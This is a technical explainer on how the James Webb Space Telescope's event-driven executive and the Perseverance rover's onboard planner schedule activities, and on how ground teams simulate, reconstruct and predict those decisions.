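Webb's executive is simpler than one that must satisfy every rule in a temporal network. It can check one window at a time because it may drop a visit that no longer fits. It also drops visits for other reasons. For example, after some instrument errors, it marks the instrument as unavailable and skips all work that needs it until people on the ground have investigated. Schedulers can therefore predict when a visit might run more confidently than they can predict whether it will run at all.

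Forecasts of Webb's observations become more exact as the date approaches. According to STScI's *Planning and Scheduling Observations with Hubble and Webb*, the long-range plan covers the next 12 to 18 months and gives most observations a window of about eight weeks. STScI publishes approximate start and end times about seven days before the week of an observation, according to its *Explanation of Visit Information*. Most visits run at about those times, but Webb may be ahead of or behind schedule, and an instrument fault or an urgent new target can disrupt the week. Afterwards, STScI replaces the forecast times with the actual ones. It lists a visit as "skipped" if a necessary condition was not met, and as "failed" if problems during the visit badly reduced the quantity or quality of the data.

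Some observations have little flexibility in when they start, such as those that must catch a particular phase of a repeating event. In *High-level simulation of JWST event-driven operations*, Henry and Kinzel (2012) recognized before launch that these would complicate a design meant to avoid gaps when visits fail or their durations are uncertain. If everything before a fixed-time observation finishes early, the telescope may have to wait. STScI therefore charges an extra hour of telescope time for each visit whose start window is shorter than an hour (*Time Constrained Observations*).

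Operators face the same problem when they want to command the telescope themselves, because they need it to be free during a radio contact. Schedulers insert a "real-time visit" whose window matches the contact, and the onboard software waits for them to take control. If nobody takes control in time, the software skips the rest of the visit and continues with the plan. If operators take control but do not hand it back before the window expires, the software stops the plan, since it may no longer be safe to proceed.

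Arvai, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Operating NASA's James Webb Space Telescope*, report two or three of these visits a month. The team sends up new observations once a week, so three to ten days of work are always on board. Webb collects science data more than 80% of the time, and Zak and Crawford count 10,220 visits between July 2022 and January 2025. These figures show that the method keeps the telescope busy over a long mission, but they do not measure how closely the visits matched their forecast times.

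### What bounds on time leave out

A rover can follow every timing rule in its plan and still run out of energy. Suppose that while driving, the rover in the example draws 150 watts more than its generator supplies. A 60-minute drive takes 150 watt-hours from the battery, and a 100-minute drive takes 250. If the battery can spare only 200, the longer drive is unsafe, but both drives satisfy the constraints in the temporal network. To rule out the longer one, the team needs a power model as well as limits on duration. Even then, the energy estimate may be wrong, because rough ground can increase the rover's power draw as well as its driving time.

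Webb's operators have a similar problem with momentum. Sunlight pushes on the telescope, and six spinning wheels absorb the push to keep it pointing steadily. When the wheels near their maximum speed, Webb has to fire its thrusters to slow them, which uses fuel. Schedulers arrange the visits so that the effects of different pointings largely cancel out. But Zak and Crawford note that event-driven timing can make the momentum differ significantly from the forecast. For instance, a skipped visit removes a pointing that the balance depended on.

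The executive therefore checks momentum separately from time. Before a visit, it adds the momentum build-up predicted for that visit to the current measured value. If the total exceeds a limit, it fires the thrusters first. This delays the visit, and if the delay runs past the visit's latest start time, the executive skips it. By the time of Zak and Crawford's report, the executive had triggered only one such unplanned firing, in June 2023, during a gap of more than five and a half hours between visits.

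Webb's data storage is also limited. The telescope empties its recorder during radio contacts, so several missed contacts can leave it short of space. When free space falls below one threshold, the executive no longer starts the secondary observations that other instruments make alongside the main one. Below a lower threshold, it stops the whole plan, even if the next visit's window is open, and only operators on the ground can restart it.

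## How does Perseverance's onboard planner decide?

Perseverance's onboard planner uses expected durations to build one complete schedule with definite times, and builds another when events depart from that schedule. It works this way because it has to manage energy, heat and data as well as time, so bounds on start times are not enough, and because the team lacked the best- and worst-case durations that temporal networks depend on (Agrawal, Chi and colleagues, 2021, *Analyzing the effectiveness of rescheduling and Flexible Execution methods to address uncertainty*).

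Its instructions come from the plan file. Rabideau and Benowitz (2017), in *Prototyping an Onboard Scheduler for the Mars 2020 Rover*, list what the file contains for each activity:

- a priority, an expected duration and one or more execution windows, each with a cutoff time
- the rates at which the activity uses energy and produces data, and its peak power
- the parts of the rover that need heating
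- any activities that have to finish first, and whether they have to succeed
- "resource bits", which keep activities that share a bit from running at the same time (for example, an arm movement and a drive)

The file also sets limits for the whole plan, including the lowest battery charge, the charge at handover and the amount of new data. It labels each activity as mandatory or optional. Ground operators have approved the optional activities, but these run only if resources allow. Every mandatory activity has a higher priority than every optional one, so the planner sets aside resources for the mandatory activities first.

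### Building a schedule

The planner begins by reading the rover's current state, such as its battery charge and which activities have finished. It puts the radio passes on the schedule, since it cannot move them, along with any activities that are about to start. It then takes the remaining activities in priority order. Gaines (2022), in *The Mars 2020 On-Board Planner*, gives the steps for each one:

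1. Find the start times that satisfy every constraint except heating and energy.
2. Add any heating the activity needs.
3. Find start times with enough energy, and add time awake if the rover would otherwise be asleep.
4. Adjust the heating where it overlaps with heating for other activities.
5. Place the activity and update the forecast of every resource.

To find when a new activity can start, the planner keeps a timeline for each resource, which forecasts the resource's value through the rest of the plan. It tries the activity at each point where a timeline changes and checks whether the result would break a limit. This gives a set of valid start intervals for that timeline. The activity can start only at times that are valid on all the timelines, so the planner keeps only the times when the intervals overlap.

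Suppose the rover has to take 30 minutes of pictures after a drive, and the camera may not run during a radio pass from 13:00 to 13:20. The choice of start times might narrow like this:

| Constraint | Start times that remain |
|---|---|
| Execution window | 11:00–15:00 |
| The drive ends at 12:10 | 12:10–15:00 |
| No pictures during the pass | 12:10–12:30 and 13:20–15:00 |
| Another device needs too much power until 12:25 | 12:25–12:30 and 13:20–15:00 |

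The camera cannot start between 12:30 and 13:20 because it would still be running when the pass began, or would start during it.

The length of a preheat depends on when it starts, so the planner looks it up in a table that the team sends from Earth. It treats temperature as constant within short intervals, such as 15 minutes, to avoid considering every minute. It can also let two activities share the heating of the same part, so an activity may need less energy if a similar one comes just before it.

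The rover's computer drains the battery whenever it is awake, even if it is idle, so the planner assumes that the rover is asleep unless an activity needs it awake. *Scheduling with Complex Consumptive Resources for a Planetary Rover* (Chi, Chien and Agrawal, 2020) explains how the planner adds time awake. If an activity fits inside an existing awake period, the planner changes nothing. If the activity is far from every existing awake period, the planner creates a new one. If the activity overlaps the edge of an awake period, or is so close that the rover would have to shut down and wake again soon after, the planner extends that period.

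Extending an awake period further uses more energy, so the energy an activity needs depends on its start time. The planner divides the valid intervals by the kind of awake period they would need, then tests only the time in each piece that is nearest the activity's preferred start time. This avoids calculating the energy for every possible time. Chi, Chien and Agrawal call this method Probe. The 2017 prototype chose the earliest valid time instead.

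*Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021) describes two stages at which the planner can fail to schedule an activity. First, it may find no start time that meets all the activity's basic constraints. Second, it may find such times, but the rover cannot provide enough heat or energy at any of them. In either case, the planner leaves the activity out and moves on to the next. If the planner does schedule the activity, it keeps its place for the rest of that scheduling run. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) confirms that the planner will not move or delete it to make room for another.

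### Why it makes only one pass

Many planners, including Remote Agent's, backtrack, meaning they undo earlier choices when they reach a dead end. Remote Agent could take more than an hour to make a plan, but Perseverance's planner has to respond while the rover is working.

The planner also has very little computing power. The rover's RAD750 processor runs at 133 MHz and divides its time among about 90 software tasks, many of them more urgent than planning. Bhaskaran, Agrawal and colleagues estimate in *Using a Model of Scheduler Runtime to Improve the Effectiveness of Scheduling* (2020) that a typical laptop has several thousand times the computing power the rover allots to the planner. The design target was to finish a schedule in under 30 seconds, with a hard limit of 60 seconds.

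A planner that backtracks may finish quickly on one plan and search for hours on another that looks similar. A planner that makes a single pass without backtracking has a much shorter worst-case running time. Rabideau and Benowitz calculated that their prototype's worst-case running time grew with the cube of the number of activities, so twice as many activities could take eight times as long. In typical cases, they expected growth closer to the square of that number.

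Bhaskaran and colleagues found that the battery's charge had a large effect on the planner's running time. With 60 activities in a row and a well-charged battery, the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of activities. With a low battery, the planner had to insert a sleep after each activity or small group and recalculate the energy forecast each time, so the running time grew with the square of the number of activities.

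The planner limits how many activities it considers at once. The set it considers has to include all the mandatory ones, so that the planner reserves resources for them. Extra optional activities wait in a "hopper" and join the set as the rover completes others. An optional activity may therefore be missing from the morning's schedule because the planner has not considered it yet.

The team also proved that the planner always finishes running. Reich and Chien explain that it does so because the size of the input limits the work in every part of the algorithm. An earlier version included a root-finding step, which solves an equation by repeatedly improving a guess. The team replaced that step with a reversed version of the preheat table, where the software can look up the answer in a fixed amount of time.

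### What the planner can miss

Rabideau and Benowitz give a simple case in which a single pass fails. Two activities, A and B, cannot run together. A has the higher priority and may start at any time, but B has to start at time zero. The planner considers A first, places it at time zero, and then cannot schedule B. A planner that could move A would have scheduled both, with B first and A after it.

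The order of priorities therefore expresses which activities matter most and also determines which ones the planner can fit in. If activity B depends on activity A finishing, A needs the higher priority even if B is more valuable. Otherwise, the planner considers B before A is on the schedule and rejects B because its condition is unmet. The designers debated whether the rover should sort out such dependencies itself, but left the order to the team on the ground so that the software would not override their intentions. A ground tool searches for a good order before uplink.

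Testing only one moment in each interval can also cause the planner to miss a valid time. In the picture-taking example, the battery might be too low for a start at 13:20 but not for one at 13:40, after the rover has slept longer. If the planner tests only 13:20, it may leave the pictures out. It will not, however, accept a time that breaks a limit in its forecast. Computer scientists call this kind of method "sound" but not "complete".

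*Validation of Flight and Ground Autonomous Scheduling* (Chien, Agrawal and Chi, 2019) compares Probe with a slower method that finds every valid time. The slower method did only slightly better, and only when both methods had to place the next activity in the same partly filled schedule. Lengthening each wakeup from 5 minutes to 30 and each shutdown from 10 to 60 widened the gap, but the rover's real wakeups and shutdowns are short.

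These losses were acceptable because the mission never required the best possible schedule. According to Rabideau and Benowitz, it did not even require the planner to fit in every mandatory activity. The ground team had to send a plan in which they would all fit under normal conditions. The designers also wanted the software to be "relatively predictable to the operators". A person can follow a single pass from the highest priority to the lowest and see why the planner placed each activity where it did, though small changes to high-priority activities can alter the placement of everything below them.

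### When the planner makes a new schedule

The planner can correct some of its poor choices later because each new run starts from scratch. It may move any activity that has not started or is not about to start, and reconsider those it left out. According to Reich and Chien, several events trigger a new run:

- A new plan takes control.
- The rover wakes up.
- An activity fails, or the software aborts or vetoes it.
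- An activity ends earlier or later than scheduled by more than a set amount.
- A timer runs out, which happens about once an hour while the rover is awake.

A separate mechanism, called throttling, prevents these runs from coming so close together that they starve other software of computing time.

While the planner builds a new schedule, the rover keeps following the old one for a fixed period called the commit window. Activities due to start within this window keep their places, and the planner may schedule other activities only after the window ends. Without this rule, the planner might move an activity that the rover had just begun.

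For example, suppose an activity ends early at 11:20:00 and the commit window lasts 60 seconds. Another activity due to start at 11:20:40 keeps that start time. One due to start at 11:35:00 can start sooner, but no earlier than 11:21:00, even if the planner finishes in five seconds.

A separate program, the plan controller, carries out the schedule. It runs about once a second and can start activities earlier or later than planned without waiting for the planner to build a new schedule. This is called flexible execution. If the rover is idle, the controller checks whether it can "pull" the next activity forward. If an activity isn't ready at its scheduled time, perhaps because the previous one is still running, the controller "pushes" it later. If the delay becomes too long, the controller vetoes the activity, which triggers a new schedule in which the planner may find another place for it.

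The controller can also recover some of the time lost to an overlong commit window. In the example above, if the planner finishes after five seconds, the controller may be able to start the 11:21:00 activity almost at once.

The planner can make only limited changes to the schedule. It keeps activities within their execution windows and checks the rover's state, but it does not forecast energy, because the designers assumed that shifting activities slightly would hardly affect the battery. It can bring a shutdown forward when work ends early, but using the saved energy to add an observation requires a new schedule, as does changing the order of activities or moving one from a morning window to a separate afternoon window.

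A forecaster can therefore usually expect a small deviation to shift the existing schedule by a similar amount, while a larger one can change the schedule's contents. In the simulations by Bhaskaran and colleagues, the threshold was the length of the commit window. With a 60-second window, an activity that ended 50 seconds early led only to a pull, but one that ended 70 seconds early led to a new schedule.

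### One plan, two schedules

An invented plan with four activities shows how much a new schedule can differ. The plan runs from 10:00 until handover at 16:00. The battery starts with 1,530 watt-hours and must hold at least 1,200 at handover. It must also never drop below 960, though none of the schedules here get that low. The battery gains one watt-hour per minute while the rover sleeps. For simplicity, the example ignores heating and treats wakeups, shutdowns and planning as instantaneous.

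| Priority | Activity | Expected length | Net energy used | Start time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drive (mandatory) | 100 minutes | 400 Wh | 10:00 |
| 2 | Post-drive pictures (mandatory) | 30 minutes | 60 Wh | After the drive, by 13:00 |
| 3 | Rock measurements (optional) | 60 minutes | 120 Wh | 13:00–14:30 |
| 4 | Cloud movie (optional) | 20 minutes | 40 Wh | 13:00–15:00 |

The rock measurements and the cloud movie both use the mast, so they cannot overlap.

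At 10:00, the planner places the drive and then the pictures. With these two activities and sleep for the remaining 230 minutes, the battery would hold 1,300 watt-hours at handover, 100 more than necessary. The planner then tries the rock measurements. They would use 120 watt-hours and replace an hour of sleep that would have added 60. This would lower the handover charge by 180, which is too much, so the planner leaves them out. The cloud movie would lower the charge by only 60, so the planner schedules it for 13:00. If the drive takes the expected 100 minutes, the rover carries out this schedule.

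Now suppose the drive ends 20 minutes early, at 11:20. The rover has used 80 watt-hours less and can sleep 20 minutes longer, so it has 100 watt-hours more to spare. The early finish triggers a new schedule. The planner again considers the rock measurements before the movie. This time they fit, but the remaining 20 watt-hours are too little for the movie.

| | Drive takes 100 minutes | Drive takes 80 minutes |
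|---|---|---|
| Drive | 10:00–11:40 | 10:00–11:20 |
| Post-drive pictures | 11:40–12:10 | 11:20–11:50 |
| Rock measurements | Left out | 13:00–14:00 |
| Cloud movie | 13:00–13:20 | Left out |
| Charge at handover | 1,240 Wh | 1,220 Wh |

Because of the better drive, the team loses its cloud movie and the battery ends up with less charge. Both results follow from the same rules, but someone who assumed that saving time could only add to the schedule would not have predicted either one.

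The same arithmetic gives the outcome for any length of drive, since each minute saved adds five watt-hours to the surplus:

| Length of drive, in whole minutes | Optional activities that run |
|---|---|
| 72 or less | Both |
| 73 to 84 | Rock measurements only |
| 85 to 108 | Cloud movie only |
| 109 or more | Neither |

The team can forecast the movie with confidence if it expects the drive to take 90 to 105 minutes. If it expects 80 to 90 minutes, a one-minute error in the estimate could change which observation the team receives. A real plan has far more activities, and its thresholds also depend on temperatures, battery charge and how long all the other activities take.

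### The simulations behind the design

The first design rebuilt the schedule at regular intervals. According to Agrawal and colleagues, the planner was to run every six minutes and might take up to three and a half minutes each time. Because it would run so much of the time, the designers gave it the lowest priority among the rover's software tasks, or close to it, so that it could never keep the others from running. But the other tasks kept interrupting it, which slowed it down further.

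The delay also wasted the rover's time. If an activity finished early just after a run began, the planner would not account for it until the next run, almost six minutes later. Even then, the new schedule could not change anything until that run's commit window had passed.

In *Embedding a Scheduler in Execution for a Planetary Rover*, Chi, Chien and colleagues (2018) compared this fixed cadence with rebuilding the schedule in response to events, and with a hybrid of the two. They simulated each method with and without flexible execution, for a range of planner running times. Some of their plans were artificial, and others represented five types of sol (Martian day): short, medium and long drives, work within reach of the arm, and a survey with remote-sensing instruments.

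They based the activities' actual durations on records from Curiosity. They divided each recorded duration by its predicted duration, fitted a line to the ratios, and drew random durations from a normal distribution around that line. In this model, activities ended 32% early on average. Agrawal and colleagues cite a figure of 28% from the Curiosity study. Gaines and colleagues say planners padded their estimates so that overruns would cancel later activities in fewer than one plan in 100.

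The main measure was makespan, the time from the start of the first activity to the end of the last. Chi's team compared the time each method saved with what an instantaneous planner would have saved. Across the methods, a faster planner with a shorter commit window recovered more of the time freed when activities finished early. Flexible execution helped because it could act between planner runs.

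Even an instantaneous planner could not always use an early finish. Chi and colleagues identified three reasons:

- The next activity might still be waiting for a preheat.
- A different activity, running in parallel, might be the one holding up the rest of the sol.
- The next activity's execution window might not have opened.

Agrawal's team later removed each of these features from the test plans and confirmed that they had caused the original formula to overestimate the losses. The three features are also useful to a forecaster, because in each case an early finish does not change when the sol ends.

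The 2021 study added activities that ran long and planner runs that finished early. It compared two versions of flexible execution, Extended Push and Extended Veto, which differ in how they handle overruns. Perseverance's designers chose Extended Veto with event-driven scheduling. Chien and colleagues tested this combination on realistic rover plans and found that it completed a high percentage of activities and recovered much of the time freed by early finishes.

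Because the planner runs only when needed, the designers could give it a higher priority. It now ranks above the software that finds a safe path during autonomous drives, so it is interrupted less and finishes sooner, though it can occasionally delay a drive. The estimate of its longest run fell from three and a half minutes to one minute.

Bhaskaran and colleagues assumed 15 planner runs and about 183 minutes of usable time per sol, so even one-minute commit windows would take up 8% of that time. They tried predicting each run's length so that the window could be shorter when the planner had less to do. One method used features of the plan, such as the number of activities and the battery charge. The other assumed that a run would take as long as the previous one. To keep underestimates to 5% of runs, they had to multiply the first method's predictions by 2.7 and the second's by 1.3.

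They tested both methods on six types of sol with four sets of random durations and four starting battery levels. Shorter windows helped most when the battery was low or when activities had narrow execution windows, since flexible execution could do little in those cases. The gain was modest on ordinary sols. Reich and Chien report that the team judged it too small to justify more complicated flight software, so Perseverance uses a fixed window. The fixed window also makes forecasting simpler, because the earliest time a new schedule can make changes does not depend on how busy the processor is.

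### Performance on Mars

By January 29, 2025, the planner had completed 6,917 scheduling runs over 429 sols. Reich and Chien give a range of 5 to 55 runs per sol, with a mean of about 16, close to the 15 the designers had expected. To predict what the rover will do, the team may have to anticipate anywhere from a handful of new schedules on a quiet sol to dozens on an eventful one, each starting from a state that depends on what the rover has done since the previous one.

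Gaines reports that runs take an average of 6 seconds, or 8 seconds for the first schedule of a plan, when the planner has the most activities to place. Runs take longer when more urgent tasks are using the processor. At these averages, the planner runs for a little over a minute and a half per sol, compared with 15 minutes in the earlier estimate.

In roughly its first year, the planner handled more than 22,000 activities, of which operators had requested only about 7,000. It generates the wakeups, shutdowns and heating on board, and their timing depends on the temperatures and battery charge that day.

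## Can the ground reproduce the onboard planner's decisions?

Perseverance's planner is deterministic, so a ground copy can reconstruct any schedule the rover has already made, as long as the rover has reported the planner's inputs. The team can also use the copy to predict a schedule before the rover makes it, but then they have to guess the inputs.

Let p be the plan file and settings, and let xₖ be the rover's state, including the time, when the planner starts its kth run. The schedule from that run is

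sₖ = f(p, xₖ)

where f is the scheduling algorithm. The rover then carries out the schedule on Mars, and its state at the start of the next run is

xₖ₊₁ = g(sₖ, wₖ)

where wₖ is everything the software does not control, such as wheel slip, the weather and how long an instrument takes to finish. The algorithm f contains no chance, but the team cannot know wₖ in advance.

Reconstruction needs only f. Each rerun starts from a state the rover reported, so an error in one rerun does not carry over to the next. Prediction also needs g and a guess at every w, and an early error changes the inputs to later runs. This is why Hazelrig and colleagues can call Perseverance with its planner a "non-deterministic system" even though the planner itself is deterministic.

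The planner runs about 16 times on an average sol. If the team had a 95% chance of predicting each schedule correctly, and the predictions were independent, it would get all 16 right on only 44% of sols. This estimate is rough because one cold morning can make several predictions wrong, and a later run may return to the predicted schedule because it starts from scratch.

### What an exact copy needs

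To guarantee the same schedule, the ground copy has to match the rover in five respects:

| What has to match | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Code | The ground copy has a bug fix that the rover has not received |
| Parameters | The two copies use different preheat tables |
| Initial state | The ground copy starts with a fuller battery |
| Timing of events | An activity ends early enough to trigger a new schedule on Mars but not on the ground |
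| Arithmetic | The processors round a number differently, and it falls on opposite sides of a limit |

Most small mismatches make no difference, but one near a threshold can change which activities the planner schedules. In the earlier four-activity plan, with a drive, post-drive pictures, rock measurements and a cloud movie, an 80-minute drive leaves the battery with 200 watt-hours to spare, and the rock measurements need 180. If the ground copy's charge estimate is 19 watt-hours too low, it still schedules the measurements. If the estimate is 21 too low, it leaves them out and schedules the movie instead. An error of 21 watt-hours is only 1.4% of the plan's starting charge of 1,530 watt-hours.

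### Perseverance's ground copies

The team's ground scheduler, Copilot, uses the same core algorithm as the onboard planner. It can also simulate executing a plan, which lets it predict what the onboard planner will do, according to Yelamanchili and colleagues. The team has used Copilot since landing to add wakeups, shutdowns and heating to its plans, so operators had more than two years' experience with the algorithm before the rover began to use it. Copilot now also produces the plan file. Ground computers are fast enough for it to do extra work before and after scheduling that the rover cannot do, so it is not a copy of the flight software.

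Chi, Agrawal and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Parameters for Uncertain Execution and Rescheduling Robustness*, call the scheduler inside Copilot a "surrogate" that runs on ordinary Linux workstations. They expected it to produce the same schedules as the flight version, but much faster. They also expected it to help validate the flight version, because if two implementations of one algorithm disagree, at least one has an error.

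Surface Simulation, or SSim, matches the rover more closely because it runs the flight code. It checks the plan file, generates a schedule, simulates the sol and reschedules along the way. It should also repeat many of the flight code's bugs, which is an advantage in a forecast. Its output resembles the rover's telemetry, and operators can view both in the same dashboard. One of the team's possible reasons for going back to master sequences was an SSim problem that left a gap in command checking.

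Engineers can reconstruct a planning run on Mars with a diagnostic tool called test_gen, which reruns the scheduling code from the run's initial conditions. The planner works through many partial schedules in each run, and sending them all to Earth would take up too much of the downlink. According to Reich and Chien, the rover instead sends a summary with the full schedule and the conditions at the start and end of the run. The rerun lets engineers recover the intermediate steps, including the planner's forecasts of energy, peak power and other resources. They can check the rerun by comparing its final schedule with the one the rover reported.

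The plan controller also moves activities earlier or later between scheduling runs, so the runs are not a complete record. Under the master sequence, the team could treat the plan it had sent as a good enough record of when things happened. Now a tool called AutoRML uses the latest downlink to make the as-run plan, a new copy of the plan with corrected times. Operators use this reconstruction to see what the spacecraft did and when, and to calculate the load on the battery.

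The reconstructed as-run plan also gives SSim the last known state of the schedule, from which it starts its next simulation. If the latest downlink arrived before the end of the plan, the team still has to predict the remaining hours. The rover's telemetry is useful for this because it includes the onboard planner's schedule for those hours, though later events may change it.

### Where prediction departs from flight

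Connell and colleagues list three ways SSim has to differ from the flight software. Simulated activities do not last exactly as long as real ones, so SSim uses different triggers for rescheduling. Its energy model uses a predicted battery charge, and all its temperatures are predicted.

Errors in duration affect both what the planner schedules and when it runs. If a real drive ends 20 minutes early, the planner runs again immediately, with more time and energy to spare. A simulated drive that ends on schedule may not trigger a run. The onboard and simulated planners then have different activities left to place, and may make different choices even if the real and simulated batteries hold the same charge.

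In autumn 2023, soon after the onboard planner took over, the rover had to reach a parking place for solar conjunction, when the Sun interrupts radio contact with Mars. Parjan and Gaines report that the drive went 70 meters farther than predicted, which freed a sol for other work. The forecast error changed both the current plan and the next one.

Temperature is harder to reproduce on the ground. If a motor is colder than predicted, the plan controller may extend its preheat and delay the activity that needs it. A sensor reading doesn't remove the uncertainty, because after an incomplete preheat, Reich and Chien note, nobody can be sure how far the heat has spread through the device. When heating continues while the rover sleeps, the main computer also hands control of the heaters to a separate unit, and a ground copy has to reproduce that handover correctly.

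The planner also contains workarounds for limits in the rover's hardware and older software. Hazelrig and colleagues say these workarounds reduce the margins in ways that users cannot see, so the rover sometimes seems to violate the laws of physics. An operator who reasons from temperatures and power alone will therefore make mistakes that running a copy of the flight code can avoid.

Even a perfect copy of the scheduling algorithm can predict the wrong choice if its power model differs from the one onboard, and the team had not reconciled its three power models by March 2025. If two models disagree by 21 watt-hours in the four-activity plan, the same code may choose the rock measurements with one and the cloud movie with the other. The disagreement also makes errors harder to trace, because a wrong forecast may come from the battery model, the estimated load or the length of an activity.

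The ground power model's forecasts of battery charge are too low, partly because it assumes more idle time than the rover usually has. Planners know this and get more science done by marking some activities as optional, since the model does not count the energy those activities use. Hazelrig and colleagues report that optional activities often run even when counting them would have made the model forecast too little energy.

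### Simulating one sol or many

The team originally intended to simulate many possible versions of each sol before sending a plan, an approach that Hazelrig and colleagues call "Simulate the Multiverse". Planners would have looked for bad outcomes and changed the plan to prevent them. They now simulate the most likely version, send the plan and respond to any problems that occur.

Hazelrig and colleagues argue that the way the team uses the rover leaves few substantially different ways for a sol to go. Planners limit how complex a plan can be and which activities can run together. Dependencies, heating and the scientists' time windows restrict the plan further. They say one simulation is generally enough to show how the sol will go, even if some activities happen in a different order. Planners don't have time to prepare for completely different outcomes, such as the rover drilling a rock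 instead of driving, so they don't write plans that allow them.

This reasoning works well for the main business of a sol and less well for optional activities. In the four-activity plan, the drive has an expected length of 100 minutes. Suppose its actual length follows the distribution that Chi and colleagues used in their simulations, a normal distribution with its mean at 90% of the expected length and a 10% chance of an overrun. For this drive, the mean is 90 minutes and the standard deviation about 7.8. The possible outcomes are then:

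| Optional activities that run | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both | 1% |
| Rock measurements only | 21% |
| Cloud movie only | 77% |
| Neither | 1% |

One simulation with a 90-minute drive predicts that only the movie will run besides the drive and the post-drive pictures. That prediction is wrong on nearly one sol in four, but the drive and the pictures run in practically every case, and the planner protects the battery limits by checking the rover's actual charge. The forecast is reliable for the activities that matter most, and an error about the others matters little unless the next plan depends on them.

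Adding a best case and a worst case might not help. A 70-minute drive leads to both optional activities, a 90-minute drive to the movie alone, and a 110-minute drive to neither. None of the three simulations would show the rock measurements being made without the movie, which has a 21% chance of happening.

A simulation built from the most likely durations can also give an unlikely result. Suppose two activities run in parallel, each with an even chance of finishing by noon, and a third has to wait for both. The simulation shows the third starting at noon, but if the two durations are independent, both activities finish by then only a quarter of the time. A single simulation does not show this bias or how close the plan is to losing an activity.

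Computing time would allow more simulations. A hundred simulated sols would take 33 minutes on one computer, and less on several, at the 20 seconds each that the driving group reported early in the mission. People would probably need more time than the computers, because someone would have to study the unusual cases, decide which ones justified a change, and repeat the simulations after each change, all within a shift of about six hours.

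The engineers who tested the planner made a similar choice. They dropped formal Monte Carlo testing, which would have simulated many sols with randomly chosen conditions, because they had hundreds of real plans to work with. Parjan and Gaines report that the testers adapted plans from sols 100 to 600 and ran them with the onboard planner in control. From a long series of drives in those plans, between sols 385 and 410, they estimated how much farther the rover would have driven and how much energy it would have saved. Real records preserve connections between conditions that a random model may omit, such as a cold day that slows several activities. Reich and Chien say Monte Carlo tests would have been critical if the planner had taken control at landing, when no such records existed.

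By early 2025, the team had recorded six in-flight incidents involving the planner, none of which had forced a return to master sequences. This is good evidence that the team can operate safely without simulating many versions of each sol. It is weaker evidence that the single forecast is accurate, because a sol on which the rover made a cloud movie instead of measuring a rock would not count as an incident.

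### Using simulations to choose priorities

Random simulations can also help planners write a better plan, even if none of them matches the sol that follows. Chi and colleagues used Copilot in this way in 2019, before the rover's launch. They treated the scheduler as a fixed "black box" and changed only two of its inputs, the activities' priorities and their preferred start times. Their method, Parameter Search, repeats three steps:

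1. Simulate the sol ten times with random activity durations, and build new schedules as the simulated events unfold.
2. Identify every activity that failed to run in at least one simulation.
3. Adjust the priorities or preferred times, then simulate again.

The search stops when every activity runs in all the simulations or when the available time is gone.

The crudest way to get a failed activity into the schedule is to give it the highest priority, but this may push out others. A more careful rule raises its priority just above that of the activities that need the same equipment at the same time. In the earlier example, where activity A took the only time activity B could start, the rule would move B above A, and both would fit. Giving A a later preferred time would also work.

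Changing activities' preferred times can fix problems that changing their priorities cannot. If two activities run back to back and the first overruns, the second may not get to run, and swapping them just puts the other one at risk. Moving their preferred times apart leaves a gap that can absorb the delay. Chi and colleagues tried several rules for adjusting preferred times, along with a "portfolio" that picked one of the rules at random at each step.

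They tested the method on plans of 20 to 40 activities based on the types of sol they expected on Mars. They made these plans harder by narrowing the time windows by up to 50%, reducing the starting charge to as little as 60%, or letting up to 40% of activities run late. For comparison, they set priorities at random, by each activity's latest start time, and by the order of activities in a human expert's schedule.

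Every version of Parameter Search lost fewer activities than any of these alternatives, including the expert's order. The portfolio did best overall, although some individual rules beat it on particular kinds of plan. Its average advantage over the individual rules ranged from 0.07 to 0.34 activities per sol. Chi and colleagues considered even 0.05 worthwhile, since it would save one activity every 20 sols, and Curiosity lost only one every 90 sols on average.

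Ten simulations per step are enough to find common failures but often miss rare ones. If a failure has a 5% chance of occurring on a given sol, all ten simulations will miss it 60% of the time. Each simulated sol involves about 15 scheduling runs, so adding simulations would slow a search that already took minutes for some steps. Chi and colleagues suggest importance sampling, which draws unusual cases more often and then corrects for the oversampling.

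A larger weakness is that the model draws each activity's duration independently. Ten 30-minute activities in a row might each have a 10% chance of running long. If their durations are independent, early finishes offset late ones, and the series has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of exceeding its 300 minutes. If one cause affects them all equally, the chance is 1 in 10. Real sols fall between these two cases, so a plan that looks robust in these simulations may be less so on Mars.

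Chi and colleagues also treated every activity as mandatory and judged the tuned plans by simulation, not by flight results. Their comparison shows that the search uses the model well, but not how much the search would improve plans on Mars. Choosing priorities requires a less accurate model than forecasting does. A priority order that works across many imperfect simulations can help on the real sol even if the team cannot predict which schedule the rover will follow.

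### Planners that are harder to copy

Perseverance's planner stops when it has considered each activity. Other planners keep searching for a better schedule until their time runs out, so their result depends partly on the computer's speed. A workstation might examine a million options in the time a rover takes to examine a thousand, and find a better schedule that the rover never reaches. Two runs on the rover itself could also differ if other software interrupted one for longer than the other.

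Engineers can make such a planner reproducible by stopping it after a fixed number of options instead of a fixed time. The ground copy then stops at the same point, but engineers can no longer be sure how long planning will take on the rover. Alternatively, the rover can keep the time limit and report how many options it examined. The team can then reconstruct the rover's decisions afterward, but to predict the next sol's decisions, it would still have to predict that number in advance.

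A learned policy, such as a neural network that chooses the next activity from camera images, can be as deterministic as a hand-written planner. If its parameters are fixed and it makes no random choices, a ground copy with the same inputs and arithmetic will give the same answer. Computers may add long lists of numbers in different orders, though, which can change how the sum is rounded. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to either 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which pair is added first. A difference this small changes the decision only when two options have almost equal scores.

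Obtaining the network's inputs is a bigger obstacle. To reconstruct a choice, the team needs the exact image the network received, and the compressed version in the downlink may differ. To predict a choice, the team would have to know what the camera will capture. If the policy also learns during the mission, the ground copy needs every update to its parameters. Rerunning a network reproduces its choice without explaining it, whereas rerunning Perseverance's planner shows the step at which an activity failed to fit into the schedule.

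To reproduce the decisions of several cooperating robots, the ground must also copy the messages they send each other. NASA plans to test such a team on the Moon with CADRE (Cooperative Autonomous Distributed Robotic Exploration). *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves* (Kanjumba, 2026) describes how three small rovers will spend about two weeks mapping an area together. They will elect a leader, divide the work, and revise the plan as a group if one of them runs low on charge, without a human approving each turn. Reich and Chien list CADRE as a flight of the planner MEXEC, which ran on the small satellite ASTERIA in September 2019.

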